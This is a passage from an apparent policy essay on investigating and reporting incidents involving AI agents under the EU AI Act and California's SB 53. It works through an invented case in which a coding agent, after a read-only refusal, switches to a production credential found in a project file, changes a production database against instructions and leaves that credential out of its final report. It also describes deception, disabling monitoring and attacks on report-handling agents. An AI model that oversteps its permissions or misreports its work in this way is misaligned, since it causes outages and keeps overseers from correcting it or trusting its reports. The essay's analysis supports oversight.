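| 4. Did it weigh permitted alternatives? | Reasoning trace, available tools and access requirements | Reasoning tokens, available tools, allowed autonomy, trust boundaries |
| 5. What did it do after something blocked it? | Attempted actions, tool errors and their causes | Exact tool calls, arguments and responses |
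| 6. Did it conceal anything? | Logs from other components, tool state before and after | Changes to data and memory, actions on the operating system, messages between agents |
| 7. Did its final report disclose the action? | Final output, compared with tool records | Message history, compared with tool records |
| 8. Does the behavior recur or shift? | Exact version, settings, change logs, access to the model | Enough to recreate much of the situation, but the table doesn't list the model version |

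Either list would give an investigator far more evidence than the law guarantees. Pustozerova and colleagues' list is better for tracing memory and responsibility, and Ezell and colleagues' is better for reruns. Neither includes similar runs in which nothing went wrong. An investigator would need those to judge whether an omission from the final report was unusual.

### Two reports on the invented run

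The software company would probably not have to report the invented run under the AI Act or SB 53. Its coding agent is probably not high-risk, the outage killed nobody, and the agent didn't deceive the model developer. Suppose the company fills in the four items on the California form anyway.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | June 9, 2026 |
| Why the incident qualifies | It doesn't meet the legal definition; voluntary report |
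| Description | A coding agent changed our production database despite an instruction not to. The live service failed for 50 minutes. |
| Internal use by the developer | No |

A regulator could conclude from this report that the agent broke an instruction and caused an outage. The report is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the agent knew which database it was changing, and it omits the second credential.

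A fuller report could combine fields from both proposals. In this version, the configuration file included a server name.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and harness | Exact versions and settings |
| User's instructions | Get the release tests to pass; do not touch production |
| Input before step 4 | Contained the ban, the label "release_db" and a server name with "prod" in it |
| Permitted tools | Shell and file search; the agent could also stop and ask the user |
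| Autonomy | Company policy required approval for database changes; the harness didn't enforce it |
| Identity | Read-only credential at step 2, "release_db" at step 4 |
| Source of access | Found in a project file; nobody assigned it to the agent |
| Error | Database refused the first write because the credential was read-only |
| Tool state | Column had its old name before step 4 and its new name afterward |
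| Memory and delegation | No memory written; no sub-agents |
| Final message | Disclosed the database change, but not the second credential |
| Reasoning | Full text available to investigators |

Even without the agent's reasoning, a regulator could conclude that the agent had enough information to identify the server as production, changed credentials after a refusal, and had a permitted alternative. The company would also learn that its harness had failed to enforce the approval policy. But an agent that overlooked "prod" in the server name could have produced the same log entries. To tell whether the agent knowingly overreached or made a careless mistake, the regulator would have to read its reasoning.

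With the invented rates used earlier, a report containing only the legal minimum leaves the odds of knowing overreach to careless error at 1:4. The fuller report also records the switch to another credential, which raises the odds only to 1:2. Reasoning that connects "release_db" with the ban would raise them to 15:1. The fuller report therefore helps with this question mainly by identifying the passage of reasoning an investigator should read. If the provider won't release that passage, the company can complete every other field and still have no firm diagnosis.

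### Confidentiality and leaks

Both laws limit what outsiders can learn from reports. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, and from January 2027 the state will publish only anonymized, aggregated information each year. The EU's rule on keeping logs is subject to data protection law. These limits are reasonable for reports that may contain private messages or security flaws, but outside researchers can't easily check whether developers classify their incidents fairly.

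Pustozerova and colleagues suggest different levels of detail for reports meant for the public, for reproducing an incident, or for a court. For standardized reports, they recommend broad categories instead of written accounts, which could identify people or expose secrets. Categories would work well for the type of tool or the level of autonomy but badly for an agent's knowledge, because a box marked "agent aware of restriction" would not distinguish recognizing that a credential belongs to production from suspecting that it might. If an authority also suppresses rare combinations of categories to protect privacy, it could remove the unusual cases that investigators most need to study.

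Attackers could also exploit the reporting process. Someone could attack a company that must report incidents just to force it to disclose confidential information. Publishing only totals would reduce this risk, but a competitor might submit carefully designed false reports and use the change in the totals to infer what another company had reported. If companies use agents to prepare or analyze reports, an attacker could try to make those agents reveal information or hide it in the text.

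Ezell and colleagues expect that regulators may be among the few people allowed to read complete incident data, but may lack the technical expertise to analyze it. They suggest releasing part of the data publicly or regularly reporting trends to oversight bodies. The public could then check some of the regulators' work without seeing private messages.

### Reasons to record less

Companies that keep detailed logs may have more to report. The reporting deadline under SB 53 starts when the developer discovers an incident, and the one under Article 73 starts only once the provider is aware of the incident and has found at least a likely causal link to its system. A developer that never examines its agents' reasoning is less likely to discover deception, and a company that deletes its logs early may never connect an outage with its agent. Ezell and colleagues add that uncertainty about legal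 liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents at all.

SB 53's deception clause creates a further problem because the diagnosis can determine whether the developer has to report. An incident may qualify if an agent disables monitoring to deceive its developer, but it probably doesn't if the agent misunderstood an instruction and nobody gets hurt. The developer has the evidence, makes the first diagnosis and has a reason to prefer the innocent explanation. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. If the records are thin, a developer could sincerely conclude that its agent was confused.

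Confidentiality concerns can also lead to under-reporting, which Pustozerova and colleagues say has happened under the Biological Weapons Convention. Their counterexample is aviation, where EU rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, remove identifying details and generally don't punish people for reporting. Similar rules could encourage engineers to report an agent's misbehavior even if their own mistake, such as leaving a password in a file, contributed to it. Those rules would do less to persuade a developer to keep records that could damage its reputation.

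Regulators could reduce the incentive by requiring a report whenever an agent disables monitoring or uses a credential it wasn't given, whatever the developer thinks the agent intended. They could also require the developer to state on the form which records are missing, who deleted or withheld them, and why. A developer that concluded the agent made an honest mistake, but had no reasoning logs, would then have to disclose that it had none.
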